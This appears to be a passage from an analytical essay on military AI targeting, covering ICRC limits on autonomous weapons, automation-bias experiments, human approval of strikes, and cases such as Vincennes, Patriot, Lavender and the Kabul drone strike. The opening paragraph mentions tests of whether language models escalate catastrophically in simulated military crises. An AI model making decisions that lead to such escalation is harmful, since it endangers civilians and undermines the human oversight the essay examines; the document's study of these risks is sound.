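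Researchers have begun to apply the idea to language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests whether models avoid the worst violations of norms in a simulated military crisis, rather than whether they imitate officers. Such tests can reveal a dangerous tendency but can't prove that none exists. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Aviation engineers can often list the ways a part can break, but nobody has a complete list of the ways software that learned from millions of examples can fail.

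### The ICRC's proposed limits

The limits that the ICRC proposed for autonomous weapons in 2021 would reduce the harm from an undiscovered failure. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and unpredictable ones, whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armies could use them, for example to those without civilians present. People would also have to be able to supervise these weapons and intervene in time.

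These limits work even if nobody knows how the weapon compares with a soldier. A weapon that can attack only radars in a small area for ten minutes has few chances to encounter a school bus. A limit on scale also helps with correlated errors. In the snow example, an army might let the weapons make 20 decisions at a time and check the results before continuing. On a snowy day, it would expect about 10 errors in the first 20 decisions and could then stop, instead of making about 500. If the errors were independent and occurred in one of every 100 decisions on average, the pauses would help much less, because there would be no sudden rise in errors to notice. The pauses help only if somebody can recognise the errors during them, which is difficult when the targets are behind enemy lines.

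The proposals also have drawbacks. A smaller area and a shorter search leave the enemy more places to hide. A ban on targeting people would exclude a weapon even if it someday proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians, and Heller objects to refusing such weapons for this reason. The ICRC's approach is more attractive until there is evidence of that improvement, because a limit on area doesn't depend on a forecast about software.

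The limits don't specify how many minutes or square kilometres are acceptable, and a single figure would make little sense for both the open sea and a suburb. Somebody must still decide when a weapon is predictable enough, how certain to be that an area contains no civilians, and how small the chance of a disaster must be. Limiting targets to military objects also leaves proportionality unresolved, because the radar may be a lawful target parked beside a block of flats.

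## What human approval of an attack adds

A common response to machine errors is to require a person to approve each attack. The weapon then passes the intervention test and usually falls outside the official definitions of an autonomous weapon. But suppose an officer sees a vehicle on a screen with a red box around it, reads the label "rocket launcher, 94%" and presses a button. If the officer would have pressed it whatever was in the box, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the officer. Approval reduces the share of attacks that are wrong only if officers refuse wrong proposals at a higher rate than right ones.

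Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that relying on a human in the loop for protection creates "a false sense of security". An army that wants actual protection has to give the person approving an attack the means to catch a mistake.

### Four conditions for a real check

The officer first needs information that the machine did not supply. *Who Holds the Reins?*, a paper from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, argues that oversight is plausible when people have their own inputs, but may be an illusion when they depend on the same inputs as the machine. If a snow-covered lorry looks like a launcher in a thermal image, it may also look like one to an officer who studies that image, especially if the machine has already labelled it a launcher. Calling a nearby patrol would be a much better check.

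The officer also needs time. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers fighter pilots who supervise armed drones. If a drone's software produced a list of targets in the middle of a fight, the pilot might approve the list without noticing that one target was a civilian aircraft.

Competence means knowing what a lawful target looks like and how the machine tends to fail. An officer who doesn't know that the software makes more mistakes in snow has no reason to check its targets more carefully when it snows. Sometimes even an expert does worse than the machine. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The US Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. If the people who approve attacks were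 that much worse than the software, most of their refusals would be mistakes.

Finally, the officer must be free to refuse. Suppose a headquarters expects 100 strikes a day and asks officers to explain refusals but not approvals. An officer with doubts about a target then has a reason to approve it anyway. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adds that an army's standard procedures might instruct personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Better judgement by individual officers would not correct such procedures.

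An army could fail to meet all four conditions and still say truthfully that a human approved every attack.

### Reversing a decision to kill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested for it with a simulated drone mission of 12 trials. They reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each trial, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. After a robot gave its opinion, participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

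The robot told participants that it could be wrong. It didn't tell them that its opinions were random.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identified the target correctly at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identified it correctly after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

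The online participants ended up doing worse than a coin toss. This can happen because a robot that disagrees at random with a fairly good judge is usually wrong when they disagree. If a person is right 65% of the time, the robot is wrong in 65% of their disagreements, so a person who always deferred to it would be right in only 35% of those cases.

The participants were not necessarily foolish to defer to the machine. They rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100 on average, and those who changed their answers had been less sure than those who didn't. Deferring makes sense if your own memory is poor and the machine is reliable. But they had no evidence that it was, and the online participants still rated it as more capable than themselves. People changed their identifications in 65.1% of disagreements even with a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text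 box, so a humanlike appearance was not the main reason they deferred.

The participants were university students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues warn that the task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants also had nothing to check, because the marked image had disappeared. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when approvers have no independent information, but weaker evidence about officers who have some.

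### Nine countries and a military academy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. In each of ten rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and answer. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could switch to it. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

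Participants switched 23% of the time. How readily they switched after AI advice depended on their knowledge of, experience with and familiarity with AI. After adjusting for other factors, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI switched in 20% of cases, those with a moderate background in 25%, and those with the most in 16%. They conclude that beginners distrust AI slightly, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot judge it better.

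The numbers fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the study counted every switch, whether the advice was good or bad. The people at 16% may have been better at spotting bad advice, or they may have ignored more good advice. Many participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with no time limit, and guessing would have averaged 2.5.

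In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the civilians 18.2%. The cadets also switched their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

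This is encouraging for armies, and Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain it. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52%, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The analysis adjusts for practice scores and AI background but can't isolate the effect of training. The cadets also weren't tired, frightened or under orders to find targets.

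Rejecting good advice from a machine is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that it was much more common than automation bias, occurring in 44.4% of rounds for the cadets and 45.1% for the civilians. These figures are probably too high. The study says the analysis covers only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But the analysis includes 516 cadet rounds, nearly all of the roughly 524 in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions). It therefore seems to count cadets who kept their answer because the correct advice agreed with it. The result for wrong advice is more reliable because it counts only people who switched their answer.

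*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, found clearer signs of distrust. Participants often doubted that the machine understood morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody with a robot adviser described following it blindly. People may therefore be quicker to question a machine when it rates four civilian deaths as acceptable than when it misidentifies a lorry as a launcher. This conclusion is tentative because the studies used very different tasks and people's stated reasons may differ from their real ones.

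### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was in a gunfight with Iranian boats at the time. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and was flying towards the ship.

The ship's Aegis system tracked the aircraft by radar and displayed the data to the crew. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the sensor data were accurate in a review included in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). But the crew made at least two serious mistakes. An operator detected a military identification signal and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The airliner was not sending that signal, and the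 operator had left his equipment set to the area around the airfield, so he may have picked up another plane. Another crew member then reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing.

The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that the crew had misinterpreted the data on altitude, speed and bearing.

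Many people took part in this decision, but the conditions were poor for checking it well. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, and only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and his order to fire. He depended on his crew's reports, and other crew members supported the false report of a descent, though perhaps not independently. Crowe doubted that any one error was decisive, because the aircraft kept approaching and didn't answer warnings. He held Iran mainly responsible and found no culpable conduct aboard the ship, although he was judging his own country's forces.

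Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner but the crew rejected its output. Crowe's review doesn't support this. He wrote that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify aircraft types, and that doing so was "still a matter for human judgment". The crew misread correct data rather than overruling a correct recommendation.

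An automatic weapon might not have spared the airliner either. One programmed to shoot any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within ten miles would also have fired. A clearer display might have helped. Crowe suggested changing the system's large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also announced psychological testing for display operators and changes to the displays.

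### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

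The crews had few means of checking the computers' conclusions. MIT Technology Review explains that the control station displays these conclusions as icons, so if the computers mistake an aircraft for a missile, the operator sees a missile symbol. The system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the crew that shot down the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted that US Central Command attributed the shootdown to a faulty transponder on the Tornado and said that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures.

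Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days. If the software misidentified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Operators who had trained for heavy missile attacks, in which trusting the software would be sensible, would not expect nearly a third of their alarms to be friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

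Crews need to know which instrument outputs are reliable in the conditions they face, and they need a quick way to check the others. A trainer who had studied only the Vincennes case might tell crews to believe their instruments, but that advice would have made the Patriot accidents more likely.

### When software proposes the targets

Decision-support systems pass the intervention test by design, because a person takes the formal decision. Armies have used simple versions since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes newer ones that recognise vehicles in video, search intercepted messages and rank possible actions. Ukraine's Delta system, for example, combines battlefield sensor data.

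Targeting software can influence a decision before anyone is asked to approve it. If the software lists five buildings to bomb, an officer may compare the five without considering whether to wait. The software's recommendations are also harder to check when the targets are people rather than equipment. An officer can look at a picture of a launcher, but no picture shows whether a man in civilian clothes belongs to an armed group. To check that, the officer has to review the intelligence behind the recommendation.

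The best-known dispute concerns Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an account based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. A check of a sample reportedly found that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the report, the army also at times allowed strikes to kill as many as 20 civilians for one junior militant.

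The Israeli army denied this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It also said it assessed the expected civilian harm of every strike. Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", citing a later *Washington Post* investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

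Both sides' accounts come from people involved in the war, and outsiders can't inspect the approval logs that might show which is right. If the officer's description is accurate, his check could catch very few errors. Confirming that a target was a man would reveal a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a man who had been given a militant's old phone. If Kahn and colleagues are right, officers may have had more time, but commanders had still decided how much doubt to accept before the officers saw any individual case.

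The United States used its Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war with Iran. Bloomberg reported that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Central Command said that humans made the final targeting decisions. The number of targets doesn't show how carefully anyone checked them. One officer approving them all would have had 86 seconds for each, but 20 officers working in parallel around the clock would have had almost half an hour, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. Maven does reduce the number of people involved, however. In earlier exercises and operations, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people with Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 Iraq war.

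After an airstrike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 170 civilians, most of them children, the authorities began examining whether AI had been involved. Until that is known, the case can't show whether human approval of a machine's proposal failed. Approval worked, narrowly, in a less deadly incident. CNN reported in September 2026 that US Special Operations Command had produced an intelligence report, partly with AI, that contained a false claim that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Somebody with a second source of information and enough time to use it investigated further and found the mistake after aircraft had already taken off for an operation against the ship.

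### Measuring what approval adds

When approval works, it can prevent repeated mistakes as well as individual ones. An officer who notices that the software has marked three snow-covered lorries in a row as launchers can halt all copies of the weapon before they make the same mistake hundreds of times. An officer can also decide whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable, and explain that decision afterwards. But officers can explain bad decisions well, so an army should also measure how often they catch mistakes.

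Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, to three officers:

| Officer | Wrong proposals refused | Valid proposals refused | Wrong attacks that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Checks independent evidence | 60 | 45 | 40 |

The second and third officers refuse almost the same number of proposals, 100 and 105, but the third prevents six times as many wrong attacks. If an army reported only its refusal rate, readers could not see this difference.

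To get the right figures, testers need proposals that they already know to be right or wrong. Airport security uses a similar method. Software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. An army could do this in exercises, where a missed error would hurt nobody. Comparing officers with and without the software would show whether the software helps. To see what approval adds, the army should also let the software judge the same cases alone, and compare its errors with those that remain after officers have approved or refused its proposals.

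The share of false proposals has to be realistic. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If testers make a fifth of the proposals false, officers may become much more suspicious than they would be in a war where only 1% are false. At 1%, testers would need about 10,000 proposals to include 100 false ones, enough to estimate the share that officers catch to within about ten percentage points. At two minutes per proposal, reviewing them all would take about 330 hours, or two days each for 20 officers.

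The same exercise could test ways to improve the check. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. Having people record a first answer is not enough by itself, because the participants in that study did so and most still deferred to the machine. Testers could compare these changes with giving officers a second camera angle or another two minutes, and count how many more false proposals the officers refuse.

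## Comparing a machine with an organisation

By the time an officer approves an attack, analysts have usually studied the target, lawyers have reviewed it and a commander has put it on a list. If software takes over some of this work, anyone who compares it with "a human" has to pick one person out of dozens. Some of the worst mistakes also come from how people work together, for example when one team wrongly assumes that another has checked something.

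### From intelligence to impact

In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof describes how NATO forces plan attacks. She studied their doctrine, took part in courses and wargames, and spoke to more than fifty people who do this work.

The process has six phases, which overlap and repeat. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots, and a commander turns their aims into military tasks. Analysts then look for particular targets. They study how the enemy's radars, roads and depots depend on one another, which can take months, and check that the intelligence on each target is accurate and current. For example, insurgents who use a hospital as a command centre may have left a week later, and local people may have returned.

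Before adding a target to the list, staff ask whether attacking it would be lawful, whether it would serve the commander's aims, and what would happen if they left it alone. A board that includes legal and political advisers discusses the candidates with the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the civilian harm. The commander then gives final approval and assigns the attack to a unit, which makes its own detailed plan and carries it out. Afterwards, the military assesses the results and uses them to decide what to attack next.

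In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that gives her own views, Ekelhof describes the pilot's part in an airstrike. Her example is an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. The pilot already has the coordinates, a description of the target and an estimate of civilian harm. Once the aircraft is within range, its computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses a switch. The bombs then steer themselves using satellite signals. The pilot typically never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or do any legal analysis.

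People disagree about what the human in the loop contributes here. The campaign group Article 36 says that pressing a button on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, is not human control in any real sense. One could reply that the pilot knows what the target is and what the bombs will do to it. Ekelhof thinks the question should be whether the organisation, rather than the pilot, controls the important decisions, since several people make them at different times, often before anyone has chosen a weapon. She calls this "distributed control".

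Ekelhof's F-16 pilot is carrying out a planned attack. When a target appears unexpectedly, the same steps take much less time, and the pilot may have to do more of the checking. Ekelhof also relied on doctrine and on the people who apply it, so her account is better evidence of how the process should work than of how well it works in practice.

### Which human does the machine replace?

Software can take over work at almost any step, and the person it should be compared with changes each time.

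| Step | What software can do | Natural human comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Watching drone video | Find and label vehicles and people | An analyst with the same video |
| Choosing targets | Look for weak points in the enemy's networks | A team of analysts and specialists |
| Planning the attack | Estimate a weapon's effects and the civilian harm | A planner with the same data |
| Releasing the bomb | Suggest the moment of release | A pilot |
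| Guiding the bomb | Steer it to the coordinates | A pilot who aims the bomb |

If an autopilot replaced the F-16 pilot, the same people would still have chosen the compound for the same reasons. A loitering munition that searches for radars replaces the pilot and takes over some of the analysts' work, because nobody has checked whether a clinic has opened beside the radar it finds. A fair test would compare the weapon with a pilot and the people who would have checked the site.

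Much of the automation happens long before anyone launches a weapon. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85% to 90% of targeting. When she was writing, it took at least three technicians to monitor the video from one drone, and analysts spent 80% of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into a spreadsheet. The Pentagon set up Project Maven to automate such chores. If a program labels a man in a video "combatant", the label may help put him on a target list. Ekelhof argues that software that filters what people see can influence an attack as much as software that releases a weapon, or more.

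Replacing one person with a better machine can also make the organisation worse. Suppose 100 wrong targets enter the process. An analyst catches 50 of them, and a lawyer who questions the analyst catches 25 more, so 25 get through. A program then replaces the analyst and catches 60. But the lawyer now has only the program's summary and nobody to question, and catches 8 of the remaining 40. The number of wrong targets that get through rises from 25 to 32.

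### The institutions around the machine

In economics, a substitute replaces something, while a complement makes it more useful. Cars were a substitute for horse-drawn carriages, but they needed complements such as roads, petrol stations and repair shops. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay (2023) argues that debates about military AI concentrate on substitution and neglect complements.

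Commercial AI has plenty of data and many similar cases to learn from, and it operates among companies that obey the law. Wars are rare and unpredictable, information is poor, and no authority reliably enforces the rules, so success in business may be a poor guide to how AI will perform in combat. Lindsay expects armies that adopt AI to create more formal procedures to support it, and to use it mostly in settings that are already fairly orderly. He warns that the added administration could become unmanageable, and that limited conflicts could drag on while few people notice the suffering they cause.

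His argument implies that a fair comparison must include the people who support the machine. If a program needs 200 people to label its pictures, maintain its data links and update its maps, an army should compare it with what those 200 people could do without it.

Lindsay also joked that war "at machine speed" is always ten years away, which is less convincing since the American use of Maven against Iran and the drone attack in Zaporizhzhia. Both still depended on complements, because Maven draws on a huge network of sensors and databases, and people had programmed the drone's route. His prediction of more administration is harder to reconcile with the report that 20 people using Maven could do the work of more than 2,000. However, that figure covers the targeting cell and may leave out many people elsewhere who supply its data and maintain its software.

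### Intelligence beyond the individual

AI researchers face a similar choice when they define intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that calling behaviour intelligent both describes it and expresses approval of it, so any test of intelligence reflects somebody's values. They report that disability advocates have criticised standard intelligence tests for leaving out how people perform in a broader social context. An analyst who does badly on a written test may be very good at knowing which colleague to phone. Testing one AI model alone on a set of questions doesn't measure this kind of ability either.

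Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats firms, scientific communities and even humanity as a whole as collective intelligences. He thinks collectives do best on problems that people can divide into parts, solve in parallel and check independently, such as building a space shuttle. Planned targeting fits this description fairly well, so it makes sense to compare targeting software with an organisation. A sentry who has one second to identify a man in a doorway can't divide up the work, so a machine doing that job is better compared with an individual sentry.

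Neither argument shows that groups always judge better than individuals. A hundred analysts who share a false assumption may do no better than one.

### Agency shared between people and machines

The contributions of people and machines to a decision may be impossible to separate. Suppose a planner asks software to rank possible targets, rejects the top one, changes a filter and accepts the next suggestion. Neither the planner nor the software would have reached that result alone. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), the political scientist Ingvild Bode calls this "distributed agency", meaning that the capacity to decide and act comes from the interaction between people and machines.

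Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum from mostly human to mostly machine. She criticises a common engineering approach that lists what people and machines each do best and divides the tasks accordingly. This assumes that people's abilities stay the same when their jobs change, but someone who only has to watch a machine often stops paying close attention. Bode wants armies to map who or what shapes each decision. She suggests they may need to worry more about software that nominates targets than about software that processes data.

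This is a useful way to look for problems, but it isn't a measurement. Bode doesn't explain how an inspector would place a particular team on the spectrum.

In *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Peter Layton argues that AI is better at handling things that can be counted than things like morale, so armies that use it may drift towards wars of attrition. In Gaza, he writes, junior fighters were easier to find than senior commanders and came to dominate Israel's target lists. He also suggests that Ukraine's Delta system contributed to the static fighting of 2023, but admits that this cannot be proved.

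His examples are speculative, but they illustrate an effect that we could not detect by comparing software with a single operator. Software might identify every junior fighter correctly and still lead an army to spend months on the least important targets.

### The Kabul strike

Heller uses the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 as evidence that human judgement is unreliable. But the official review suggests that the failure was largely organisational. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, led the review. His team interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). His full report is classified, so the public account comes mostly from his press briefing.

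One failure was that the team did not notice a child on the screen just before the strike, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). Said told reporters that the video showed the child about two minutes before the launch, but that the child was easy to miss. A comparison with one operator is useful here because testers could show the same video to trained observers and to a program that detects people, and count how often each finds the child.

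The other failures involved more than one person. Said described "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", and Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him calling the result "an aggregate process breakdown". The Afghan broadcaster TOLOnews reports that drone operators and intelligence analysts were following several threats that day. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans outside the airport. The team believed a white Toyota belonged to the Islamic State's Afghan branch and that its occupants planned to attack the airport with explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, in fact worked for an American aid organisation represented by the ACLU, a civil liberties group.

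If a machine with perfect vision had replaced the drone's pilot, and its instructions had described the white Toyota as a car bomb, it would have followed that car and hit it accurately. It might have detected the child and held fire, if its designers had programmed it to. But officers who expected a bomb to go off among crowds of evacuees might have ordered the strike anyway. The same ten people might still have died, even if the machine had outperformed the pilot on every test of seeing and aiming.

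The military did not put this strike through the long process that Ekelhof describes. In the Pentagon's first account, which CNN (2021) broadcast the next day, a general called it a "self-defense strike". Ekelhof notes that forces acting in self-defence have less time to plan and fewer policy constraints. However, the eight hours of surveillance left time for someone outside the team to question what its members believed. Said recommended assigning people to do this in future. He also wanted teams to share more information during a mission and to review how they check for civilians.

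The organisation continued to make mistakes after the missile hit. In the account CNN broadcast, the general said that the strike had "successfully hit the target" and took further explosions as a sign of explosives in the car. The military did not admit its mistake until 17 September, after journalists had investigated on the ground. In the 19 days between the strike and the admission, commanders could have planned other strikes believing that this one had worked. A test of the operator would not have covered these later mistakes, because it would have ended at impact.

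### Giving orders in advance

Several researchers want humans to exercise control through command, before the attack begins. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that the term "meaningful human control" suggests close supervision of machines with little autonomy. They base their alternative on mission command, an approach with roots in the Prussian army. The commander sets the operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk and remains responsible for it, but lets subordinates decide how to carry it out.

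Armies already trust patrols in this way, but mission command depends on subordinates who understand the order. A machine under mission command would therefore have to pass the reasoning test, much as Britain's old definition of an autonomous system required. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines can meet some principles of mission command only in certain contexts. The commander has to set precise limits for a machine that doesn't understand its orders, which is much closer to control than the new name suggests.

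An earlier chapter with the same main title, Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a way to set those limits. Commanders would sign an "advance control directive" authorising a weapon's future actions, much as patients can sign advance care directives stating which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. As with Heller's certification, people would make the decisions at a calmer time, even if the weapon later acts too fast for them to follow or too slowly for them to stay alert.

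Before signing a directive, the commanders would work with the weapon in training, trials and simulations. A simulation could slow a cyber defence so that the commanders could examine each step, or speed up an underwater drone's long patrol. A directive for a ship's gun might allow it to fire for the next six hours at any object approaching above a certain speed, and name the officer who accepted the risk to other aircraft. After an accident, investigators could check whether the gun had stayed within those limits.

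The medical comparison has a weakness, because patients who sign a directive risk their own lives, while a commander risks other people's. A directive's value also depends on whether the beliefs behind it are true. In Kabul, a directive could have required someone outside the team to check for civilians. But if it had only authorised an attack on the white Toyota, it would have recorded the same mistake a few hours earlier. Devitt offers a method and leaves the specific legal and ethical requirements to others.

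Other proposals spread control across a system's lifetime. Bode describes models that cover the people who design, test, use, evaluate and retire the system. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that weapons could lawfully perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, if states followed steps like NATO's and people still decided when and how to use the weapons. Such arrangements give each problem to someone who can fix it, such as an engineer who can add snow-covered lorries to the training pictures, which an officer at a screen cannot do.

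### The case against a collective comparator

Organisations are much harder to test than people. An army could test 100 drone pilots in a week, but a targeting cell of 20 people is only one organisation. Sending 500 targets through it does not provide 500 independent tests, because its members share a commander and many assumptions. Ekelhof adds that the results of real attacks can be difficult to assess. Destroyed aircraft are easy to count, but it is hard to tell whether an attack weakened support for a government, and civilian deaths may not be visible from the air.

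A machine could be better than the targeting process that an army actually uses, even if it is worse than the one in the army's manual. Heller complains that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier, and comparing them with an idealised targeting process would be just as misleading. Ekelhof acknowledges that a process this complex, with people from different countries and services, is prone to error. The campaign group CIVIC (2021) wrote that the Kabul strike followed "twenty years of repeated mistakes" in American counterterrorism operations.

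The most serious objection to comparing a machine with an organisation is that it can leave nobody to answer for a death. Said found no criminal negligence in Kabul and recommended no disciplinary action, though The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike* notes that commanders could still act on his report. In December 2021, the Pentagon confirmed that it would punish no one. If the failure was spread across many people, it would have been unfair to punish one drone operator for all of it. Bode also warns against this, using the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. But the victims' relatives learned that a process had broken down and that no individual would be punished for killing ten members of their family. An organisation that explains every death this way has little reason to change, and when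 it uses software, it can blame that as well.

This is a good reason not to accept "the organisation" as the answer to who is responsible. It is a weaker reason to stop studying organisations, because investigators who looked only for a guilty individual in Kabul would have missed most of what went wrong. An army can study the whole process and still name a person who answers for each part. One officer could be responsible for confirming what a target is and another for checking for civilians, while a commander answers for the whole attack. In Kabul, somebody would then have had to sign a statement that the car carried a bomb and explain the evidence.

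An army could partly solve the measurement problem by extending the tests with planted errors from single officers to whole targeting cells, and giving only some of the cells the new software. It could record how many planted errors led to a simulated attack, and where the cells caught the others. Even 20 cells would be a small sample, but testing them would reveal failures in how people work together that testing 1,000 people individually could not.

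### When one person is the better comparator

Many questions can be answered without comparing a machine with an organisation. To find out whether software recognises vehicles in thermal images as well as a trained observer, testers should show both the same images and count the errors. They can test a bomb's guidance by measuring how far it lands from its coordinates and comparing the result with that for bombs aimed by a pilot. These tests are cheap and give a clear answer. Software that is much worse than one analyst at recognising lorries is probably not worth testing against a whole targeting cell.

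Comparing a machine with one person works best for a single bounded task where both get the same information and testers know the right answer. The rest of the organisation must also treat a result the same way whether the machine or the person produced it. Testers can check this by watching the person who handles the result next. If the lawyers question the software's identifications as thoroughly as they questioned the analyst's, the software's score against the analyst is a reasonable guide to how many wrong targets will get through. If the lawyers stop asking questions, the testers should run the comparison again with the lawyers included.
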